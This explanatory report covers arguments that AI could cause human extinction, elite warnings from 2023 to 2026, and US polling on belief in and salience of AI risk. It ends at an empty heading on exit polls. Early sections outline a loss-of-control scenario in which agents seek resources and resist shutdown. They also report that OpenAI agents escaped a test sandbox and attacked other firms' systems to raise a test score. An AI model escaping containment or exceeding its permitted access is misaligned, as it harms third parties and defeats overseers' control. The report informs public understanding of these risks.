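# Public opinion on AI risk and how risk arguments become policy

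## Who warns that AI could cause human extinction, and why?

Since 2023, many of the people who study, build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could lead to human extinction. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies today's systems, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Campaign groups give legislators the same warning. Most voters, however, encounter AI at work, in their children's schools, or when a company wants to build a data center nearby. Whether the warnings will influence those voters and lead to new laws is now a question in American politics and, to a lesser degree, in Europe.

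Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies. Existential risk also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their say over what happens. Catastrophic risk covers very large harms, such as mass casualties, including extinction. Speakers and survey writers don't always keep these meanings separate, so many of the published percentages are hard to compare.

### How AI could cause extinction

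The main scenario is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. In rough outline, the argument starts with agents, the AI programs that companies are building to carry out long tasks on their own. Training rewards an agent for reaching goals, but engineers cannot inspect the finished system to find out what its goals are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach if someone switches the agent off. If the agent is also much better than people at hacking, persuasion and biology, people may be unable to stop it.

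*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints a passage by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, in which the likely danger is an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal, not out of malice. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hinton names engineered viruses, cyberattacks and persuasion as ways AI could kill people.

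A mild version of the early steps has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked the systems of at least two other firms. The agents chose these means themselves in pursuit of a mundane goal, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports was a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

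The other route is misuse, in which a person or government uses AI to design a pathogen or cripple infrastructure. Most such scenarios would be catastrophic but leave survivors. Extinction would need a weapon that reaches everybody, though *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that AI could conceivably end humanity without ever matching human intelligence.

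People who doubt the argument usually dispute one of two claims. The first is that an AI's goals will diverge from human ones. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, suggested at a public event that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier designs would have (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The second is that society will fail to react in time. Some forecasters expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before a large one happens.

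### Frame, salience and policy support

People can defend the same law for different reasons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangerous incidents, including loss of control, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. One supporter could say that untested systems might someday kill everyone, another that the government ought to test a product before children use it, and a third that the country needs to know what AI would do in the hands of China or a terrorist group. Each of these is a frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a speaker puts first and so the reason they give for caring about it.

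Policy support is whether people favor a measure when asked about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A voter can back the testing bill in every poll and still choose a senator based on grocery prices. The way an argument is framed may also affect the two differently. A frightening speech could make AI feel urgent to someone who still distrusts the Energy Department, while a dull one could win agreement that the listener soon forgets.

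### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

Worry about advanced AI is older than chatbots. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in 2012 and 2013, when many people still treated the subject as science fiction. Mass public appeals began in March 2023, when Elon Musk and many others in the field signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the leading companies continued.

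Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that no Meta executives signed. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about pauses or licenses could still sign it.

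In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, so in principle the public could keep it in place by withholding support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside people from well outside the field, such as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

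In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the AI companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opened the year with a 20,000-word essay on AI's imminent dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breakout, employees of the leading labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This was a narrower request than the call to slow down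 that some headlines described. Willison (2026) later put the number of signers at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI itself issued a statement of support.

The warnings became more prominent in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems act on human values), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) summarizes his plan: outside evaluators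 with employee-like access to every frontier lab (a lab that builds the most capable models), antitrust waivers so that American companies can agree on safety standards, and talks with authoritarian governments so that their companies do not race ahead in the meantime. He published a second essay on November 30 with an outline for legislation. In it, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

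Elites disagree about what to do. Some want a ban, Amodei wants to limit the pace of development, and the July signers asked for a way to slow or stop it that might be used later. The vocabulary has also changed since the 2023 statement, which was about extinction. The passages of Amodei's September essay quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) list loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

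### Do they believe it?

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the people making them believe them. Surveys of researchers are useful evidence here because most respondents have no company to promote. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys since 2016. Its latest round, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

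*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their median answer to the same general question was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two good reasons to doubt that the survey mainly drew people who were already worried. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and in 2023 the respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Only about 10% of those invited took part in the latest round, and staff at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines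 would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same odds to all occupations being automatable until 2098. A survey like this is too imprecise for the difference between 5% and 10% to carry much weight.

A separate panel of AI experts gave lower estimates for a narrower outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked them in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The AI Impacts survey also counts disempowerment without mass death, which could explain most of the difference.

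Individual estimates of the risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Hinton's own estimate is 10–20% in that list and 50% elsewhere. He told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because only people who are already worried choose to study them.

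Many researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction, though they hold the belief loosely and far from all of them share it. This belief does not explain why so many of them warn about extinction first. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Someone who only wanted to name the most likely serious harm would talk about power grids and cyberattacks.

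The argument for leading with extinction is its scale. In a world of eight billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies equals 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting future generations. Most other AI problems seem small to anyone who accepts that arithmetic. *ARCHES* quotes a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, which adds that politicians may not plan far past the current administration and that nobody makes money from reducing extinction risk, so the problem is neglected unless someone presses for action. The calculation is weak because it multiplies an enormous number by a guess. AI Impacts says its own forecasts are rough estimates and that their exact figures shouldn't be a basis for action.

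The warning also had a tactical purpose. A legislator cannot easily judge a technical argument about how AI systems acquire goals, but can see that two Turing laureates and three chief executives have signed the same sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists "common knowledge" among its aims, meaning that each worried expert should know that the others are worried too. The announcement described bringing the risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise without seeming eccentric. The tactic worked by that measure. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and President Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and the heads of the largest companies signed an accord with Trump that month, though it was voluntary.

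### The suspicious explanations

In May 2023 the Los Angeles Times asked whether the one-sentence statement was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI czar, has made this accusation the longest. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in Sacks's favor, collects his statements. In May 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of grabbing headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". In the same interview, he said that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry.

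By October 2025 the accusation had become one of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. As in other industries, testing and paperwork cost a large company little relative to its revenue but can put a small one out of business, so an established firm may profit from strict rules. In August 2026 Sacks called federal pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues, and predicted that it would let China win the AI race.

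A version of the charge from the other political direction is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that each of his proposals suits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of rivals. Karpf also objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". An observer learns little about motives from proposals that sincerity and self-interest would both support.

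Trump went further than either, writing on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* (2026) reproduces the posts. The next day, Johnson interpreted Trump more mildly, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, objected to the word "hoax". Trump also asked, rhetorically, when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that the companies seek regulation for profit, since they would not profit from rules that bankrupted them.

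Some skeptics also have a financial interest in the debate. Jensen Huang, who has called the fears overblown, heads Nvidia, whose chip sales would suffer in a slowdown. Share prices fell in response to news that AI growth might slow, on the morning of Trump's post, according to The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026). Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of technology stocks.

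### Telling the motives apart

A little evidence suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. People with nothing to sell are worried too. The academic surveys show substantial worry, and Bengio and Hinton work outside the companies. Altman also wrote the passage about an indifferent AI in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

Private statements are another test of whether the warnings are publicity. If they are, executives should sound more frightened on stage than among colleagues. Coxon, a former employee, reports the opposite, that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private. This is one person's account, but internal messages released in a lawsuit or an inquiry could confirm or refute it.

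Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than speeches. Coxon gave up a job, as did Joe Benton, a member of a safety team at Anthropic, who wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Anthropic gave something up with its six-week delay, but little compared with the share sale it went on preparing. The strongest test would be whether a company supports rules that would hurt it, such as strict legal liability for harm, or testing duties that exempt small competitors. Support would be strong evidence against regulatory capture, while opposition from a company that welcomes every rule it already follows would be evidence for it.

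Current evidence suggests that the researchers warn of extinction largely because they believe it could happen. Belief also explains much of why company leaders give the same warning, and commercial interest probably affects which remedies they propose more than whether they are afraid.

It is unclear whether these warnings persuade anybody else. Many campaigners and political consultants think that elites talk about extinction while voters respond to concerns about jobs, children, power bills, or keeping people in charge. Some recent evidence fits this view. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash in the November 2026 midterms, behind more familiar concerns. But in a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI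 Safety's sentence, which explicitly mentions extinction. Voters may differ from elites in what they believe, how much they care, or which laws they would support, and a difference in one of these need not mean a difference in the others.

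## Do voters believe that AI could end humanity?

Most Americans say that AI could end humanity, but only about a third call that a high risk. In national polls from autumn 2026, the share who seem worried ranges from 33% to 73%, mostly because the questions differed.

The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Public First surveyed adults for Politico just after Amodei published his September essay, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a similar figure, 62%, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters. The low figure, 33%, is from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in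 ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Poll | Wording, as published | Result | Dates and sample | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat); 25% not | Released September 30; US adults | Worry |
| Politico and Public First, in The Blaze | How big a risk there is of AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate or higher (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) | September 13–15; 2,064 US adults, online | Size of the risk, with a low bar |
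| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | AI "could get out of control and risk the future of humankind" | 62% agree | September 30 to October 5; US registered voters | Possibility |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Whether the growth of AI brings a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% high risk | Published October 21; US adults | Size of the risk, with a high bar |

### Possible, worrying or likely

People can agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk even if they think this is very unlikely. Quinnipiac asked about worry, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Politico and ABC asked people to rate the size of the risk, but Politico's headline figure includes everyone who chose "moderate", while ABC's includes only those who chose "high".

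Someone might put the chance of disaster at 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. That person could honestly agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement, tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and tell Politico that the risk was moderate. They might still hesitate to call it a high risk in the ABC poll, which also listed hacking, something that happens every day. The same belief would then count toward the large numbers in the first three polls but not toward the small number in ABC's.

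The polls also agree more than their headlines suggest. Not counting "moderate" answers, 37% of adults in the Politico poll saw a significant risk or near certainty, which is close to ABC's 33%. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, a slightly lower share, 27% of voters, said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Together, the polls suggest that around six in ten Americans think AI could end humanity, and about three in ten think this is likely or a high risk.

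News reports often lump together respondents who chose different levels of risk. According to the subheading of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and a larger share chose a higher level of risk.

It is hard to know how many of the 17% who told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity really believe it. Some people click through online surveys without much thought. In an early survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, some respondents did not tick industrial robots when asked which products use robotics. Lapses like this were related to how long people had spent on the survey. Others may answer sincerely but have no settled view. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polled Americans on AI risk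 in April 2023, worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in these polls. Shortly before the Rethink Priorities survey, a YouGov poll found that 18% of Americans were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have meant that the outcome was probable, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. It therefore asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Quinnipiac's 73% is open to the same doubt, because a person can be very concerned when an interviewer raises the end of humanity and then not think about it again for months.

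### How wording changes the answer

Answers depend heavily on whether a poll sets a deadline and how long it is. In the 2023 YouGov poll, which set no deadline, 44% of Americans called extinction from AI likely (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely). Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within ten. The two surveys also used different answer scales, so the deadline may not explain the whole drop from 44%, but the difference between 22% and 9% comes from a single survey in which only the period changed.

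None of the four questions in the autumn 2026 polls, as published, included a time frame. Insiders such as Hubinger and Coxon were warning about the next decade or less, but a respondent who told Politico that the risk was significant may have been thinking of 2150. The polls therefore do not measure how many voters believe the insiders' claim.

People may also hide their real views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, the 2023 survey asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Either embarrassment or a tendency to overestimate how frightened others are could explain the gap, and the researchers could not separate the two.

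Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose among dangers. When the same survey asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, which came behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics. This is consistent with the higher figures, because the question recorded only each person's top choice, and someone can think AI is quite dangerous but nuclear war more so.

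Even the way a question describes AI may affect people's answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, describing it as computers that can think for themselves. Only 9% expected more good. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that phrase, and 48% leaned toward more good. Its question also offered more finely graded answers, and its sample was three times as large, but Monmouth's wording probably made some people think of hostile machines.

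In the July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. When Rethink Priorities asked the general public about the same statement that year, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Some of the difference may be because one poll covered voters and the other all adults, but the answer options may matter more, since many people with no firm opinion will choose a neutral option if they see one. Agreement is also a poor measure of how likely people think extinction is, because the statement is that reducing the risk should be a priority, and someone who thinks the chance is tiny could agree with that.

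### Extinction compared with other fears

When a poll covers several dangers, extinction usually ranks below the more familiar ones. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, the share of Americans who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for growing economic inequality, and 33% for extinction.

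The order was similar in the Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, where 62% of voters thought AI could put humankind's future at risk and 84% called it a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

The gap between worry about jobs and worry about extinction also depends on how the question is worded. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while 58% feared that it could risk the future of humankind, according to Government Technology. A similar share, 61%, were concerned about AI's electricity use. The gap between jobs and extinction was 13 points in that poll, but 32 points in the ABC poll, where people had to say "high risk". Americans will say they are concerned about nearly everything on such a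 list, but far fewer will call the end of humanity a high risk, because that is a stronger claim.

People can also rank extinction low and still take it seriously. Hacking and layoffs are already happening, so people can call them high risks without speculating, and extinction would be far worse than either. Strikingly, a third of the country still puts extinction in the top category. About as many people (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, which it already does for many users.

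Voters who fear for humanity's survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than of loss of control, the scenario at the center of the researchers' warnings. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked adults which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about what people will do with them. Both questions were about harm in general, so they don't show what kind of extinction people have in mind, but they suggest that a voter who agrees with Hinton that AI could end humanity may be thinking of terrorists or a hostile government. In 2023, one respondent wrote that governments turning the technology on their own people were a much greater danger than any rogue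 AI.

### Why some people disagreed in 2023

That comment comes from a second survey, in which Rethink Priorities asked a new group of Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and why or why not. This time 31% disagreed. Researchers sorted the dissenters' explanations by theme, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

| Reason given | Share of dissenters |
|---|---|
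| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was about how AI ranks against other risks. Many dissenters thought it excessive to list AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many others named climate change as more urgent. This reason was more common among younger dissenters (43%) than older ones (28%). People who gave it may still think AI is dangerous. Fewer dissenters, about a quarter (7% of everyone surveyed), wrote that AI would not cause extinction, though others may have thought so without writing it down.

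People who gave "not yet" answers mostly based them on what AI could do at the time. One person could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and nothing had come of it. Rethink Priorities thought that readers concerned about AI safety might be surprised by how many respondents were unworried simply because AI was still weak, without explaining why it would stay weak or why there would be time to react later.

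People who trusted humans to control AI tended to give a technical reason, such as that AI "will only do as programed" or that someone could turn the computer off. These views were easier to hold in 2023 than after OpenAI disclosed the breakout of its agents in July 2026. It is unknown whether the incident changed the minds of people who had argued this way, but there is little sign of a change in the overall figures.

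### Change since 2019

Before chatbots became popular, Americans ranked AI low among global risks. In the GovAI survey, published in 2019, respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 15 such risks. They gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, compared with 69% for natural disasters and 68% for cyberattacks. AI ranked second to last on impact, just above failure to address climate change.

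By May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, in a sample of 4,415 adults. The question in the 2019 survey was so different that comparing the two results can't show how much opinion changed.

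The Reuters/Ipsos figure has hardly changed since then. In August 2025, 58% of adults agreed and 20% disagreed. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters agreed. These figures cover different groups, so the four-point difference doesn't show a rise. Among registered voters alone, the share was roughly the same on both dates.

The stability is surprising because, in between, OpenAI's agents escaped, researchers resigned in public, and the heads of AI companies asked for a slowdown. By September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown and stronger safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

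One explanation is that most people open to the idea had already accepted it by 2023. Another is that the question is too blunt. A voter who thought in 2025 that AI could conceivably endanger humanity, and by October 2026 thought that it probably would, gave the same answer both times. Some evidence suggests that worry has become more intense. YouGov found 18% of Americans very concerned in 2023, and Quinnipiac found 38% in 2026. However, YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to be concerned about. Estimates of likelihood show no similar jump. In 2023, YouGov found that 44% considered extinction at least somewhat likely, compared with 27% in The Argument's 2026 poll, although these questions also differ. A pollster could settle the matter most simply by repeating one of the 2023 questions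 word for word.

Americans' general attitudes to AI have clearly worsened. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year. The figure was 53% in September, after the summer's incidents and warnings. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had cooled toward AI, young adults most of all, after two years of warming to it. The share who thought AI could endanger humanity stayed flat over the same period, so fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main reason for the change. Worries about jobs and education are more likely reasons, since growing majorities told Quinnipiac that they feared for both.

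Europeans were at least as cautious about AI as Americans in the years before ChatGPT. GovAI compared its American results with those of Eurobarometer, the European Union's public opinion survey, on whether AI and robots need careful management. In the EU as a whole 88% agreed, in the United Kingdom 91%, and in the United States 82%. Most of the difference is due to Americans who answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, about 93% agreed in both the United States and the EU. Within the EU, agreement ranged from 75% of all respondents in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. Somebody worried only about accidents with factory robots could agree with a statement this mild, so the comparison is evidence of caution about AI but little evidence about whether people believe it could cause extinction.

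### Party differences

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a serious risk of extinction, but many Republicans see one too. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans called the risk high. Politico grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote. The figures reported in The Blaze add up to 72% of voters on the left and 61% of those on the right who saw at least a moderate risk. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the gap came from people who called the risk "significant", who made up 26% of the left and 17% of the right.

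The 16-point gap between the parties on extinction is about half the size of their gap on inequality and close to their gap on job losses. Two-thirds of Democrats saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their own household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

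The pattern looked different in 2023, at least on one question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. The gap probably had more to do with views on climate change than with views on AI, because each person could choose only one cause and Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change.

Trump's "hoax" post appeared while Public First was collecting answers for Politico. About a month later, nearly a quarter of Republicans still told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. That share might have been larger without the post, but the published results include no earlier answers to the same question for comparison. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, a third of Republican voters said that the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or not taking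 them seriously at all.

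## How much does AI matter to people when they vote?

In mid-2026, AI was a low priority for nearly all American voters, including most of those who thought it was likely to cause human extinction. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, according to Jain. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it was likely and included AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who considered extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else, and rounding alone could explain the difference. Most of the voters who picked AI did not think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other worries about it.

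Five months later, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 56% of midterm voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Dozens of towns also voted to restrict data centers on election day. Opinion probably moved between June and November, but most of the gap between 6% and 56% comes from how the two polls asked the question, and most of the November evidence is about data centers rather than dangerous AI.

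### Why people who fear AI rank it low

When a poll asks voters to name their top two issues, immediate concerns such as bills easily outrank a danger with no set date. Jain argues that the danger "stays theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Consistent with this, voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

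Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending the national right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but it was hard to tell from polls how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows the same pattern, voters could give it little weight for years and then suddenly care much more. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that this shift would take a crisis.

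Voters also need candidates who differ on AI. If neither candidate for a House seat has said anything about superintelligence, a voter who fears it can't act on that fear by choosing between them, and may as well decide on another issue, such as taxes. People may also have psychological reasons for tuning out talk of extinction, but AI's low priority among voters can be explained without those reasons.

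### How pollsters measure salience

Few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem when asked an open question, the hardest test for any issue. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) phoned 1,200 adults and asked them to name that problem without offering any answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks the replies monthly. From May to July, under 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI. In August and September the figure was 1%. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living. The method may undercount AI a little, because Gallup could file a complaint about losing work to a chatbot under unemployment, and a complaint about a power bill under the cost of living.

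Other pollsters offer a list of issues. In a typical example, Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options and then the second biggest from the rest. A list can remind people of an issue they would not have thought of, but when they can pick only two, an issue that everybody ranks third scores zero.

MaxDiff avoids that problem by repeatedly showing people small sets of issues and having them pick the most and least important. The firm Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, uses it to track several dozen issues. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other. A second set of slides from the firm, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked AI 30th of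 40.

Although AI ranked 29th, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that it had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, several of which have decided elections. But a ranking does not show how far apart the issues are. If those in the middle are nearly tied, a small change in opinion can move an issue up many places.

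*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the think tank ITIF, attacks the Blue Rose slides as campaign material. It objects that one question made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs, and that the last slide measured which videos won support for Democrats. Both are fair complaints about how the firm measured policy views, but they only slightly weaken the case for the ranking, which came from a question that simply asked which issue was the most important facing America.

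Issues get the highest importance scores when people rate each one separately, because they can call all of them important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported Gallup's results from just before the election, when the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, which would be unlikely if everyone could choose only two issues. The exit poll also used a rating question.

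| Method | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% named computers or technology |
| Top two issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |
| MaxDiff | Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 29th of 39 issues |
| Rating | NBC News exit poll, in Engadget, November 2026 | 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor |

These results are compatible, because the same voter could think of prices unprompted, leave AI out of a top two, rank it in the middle of a long list, and still agree, when asked, that it was a major factor. Ipsos found the same pattern earlier in 2026. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down. But Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson told The Verge that when the firm asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centers did not reach the top of the list.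 He attributed this to a crowded news year, which left little room for another issue.

### The exit polls

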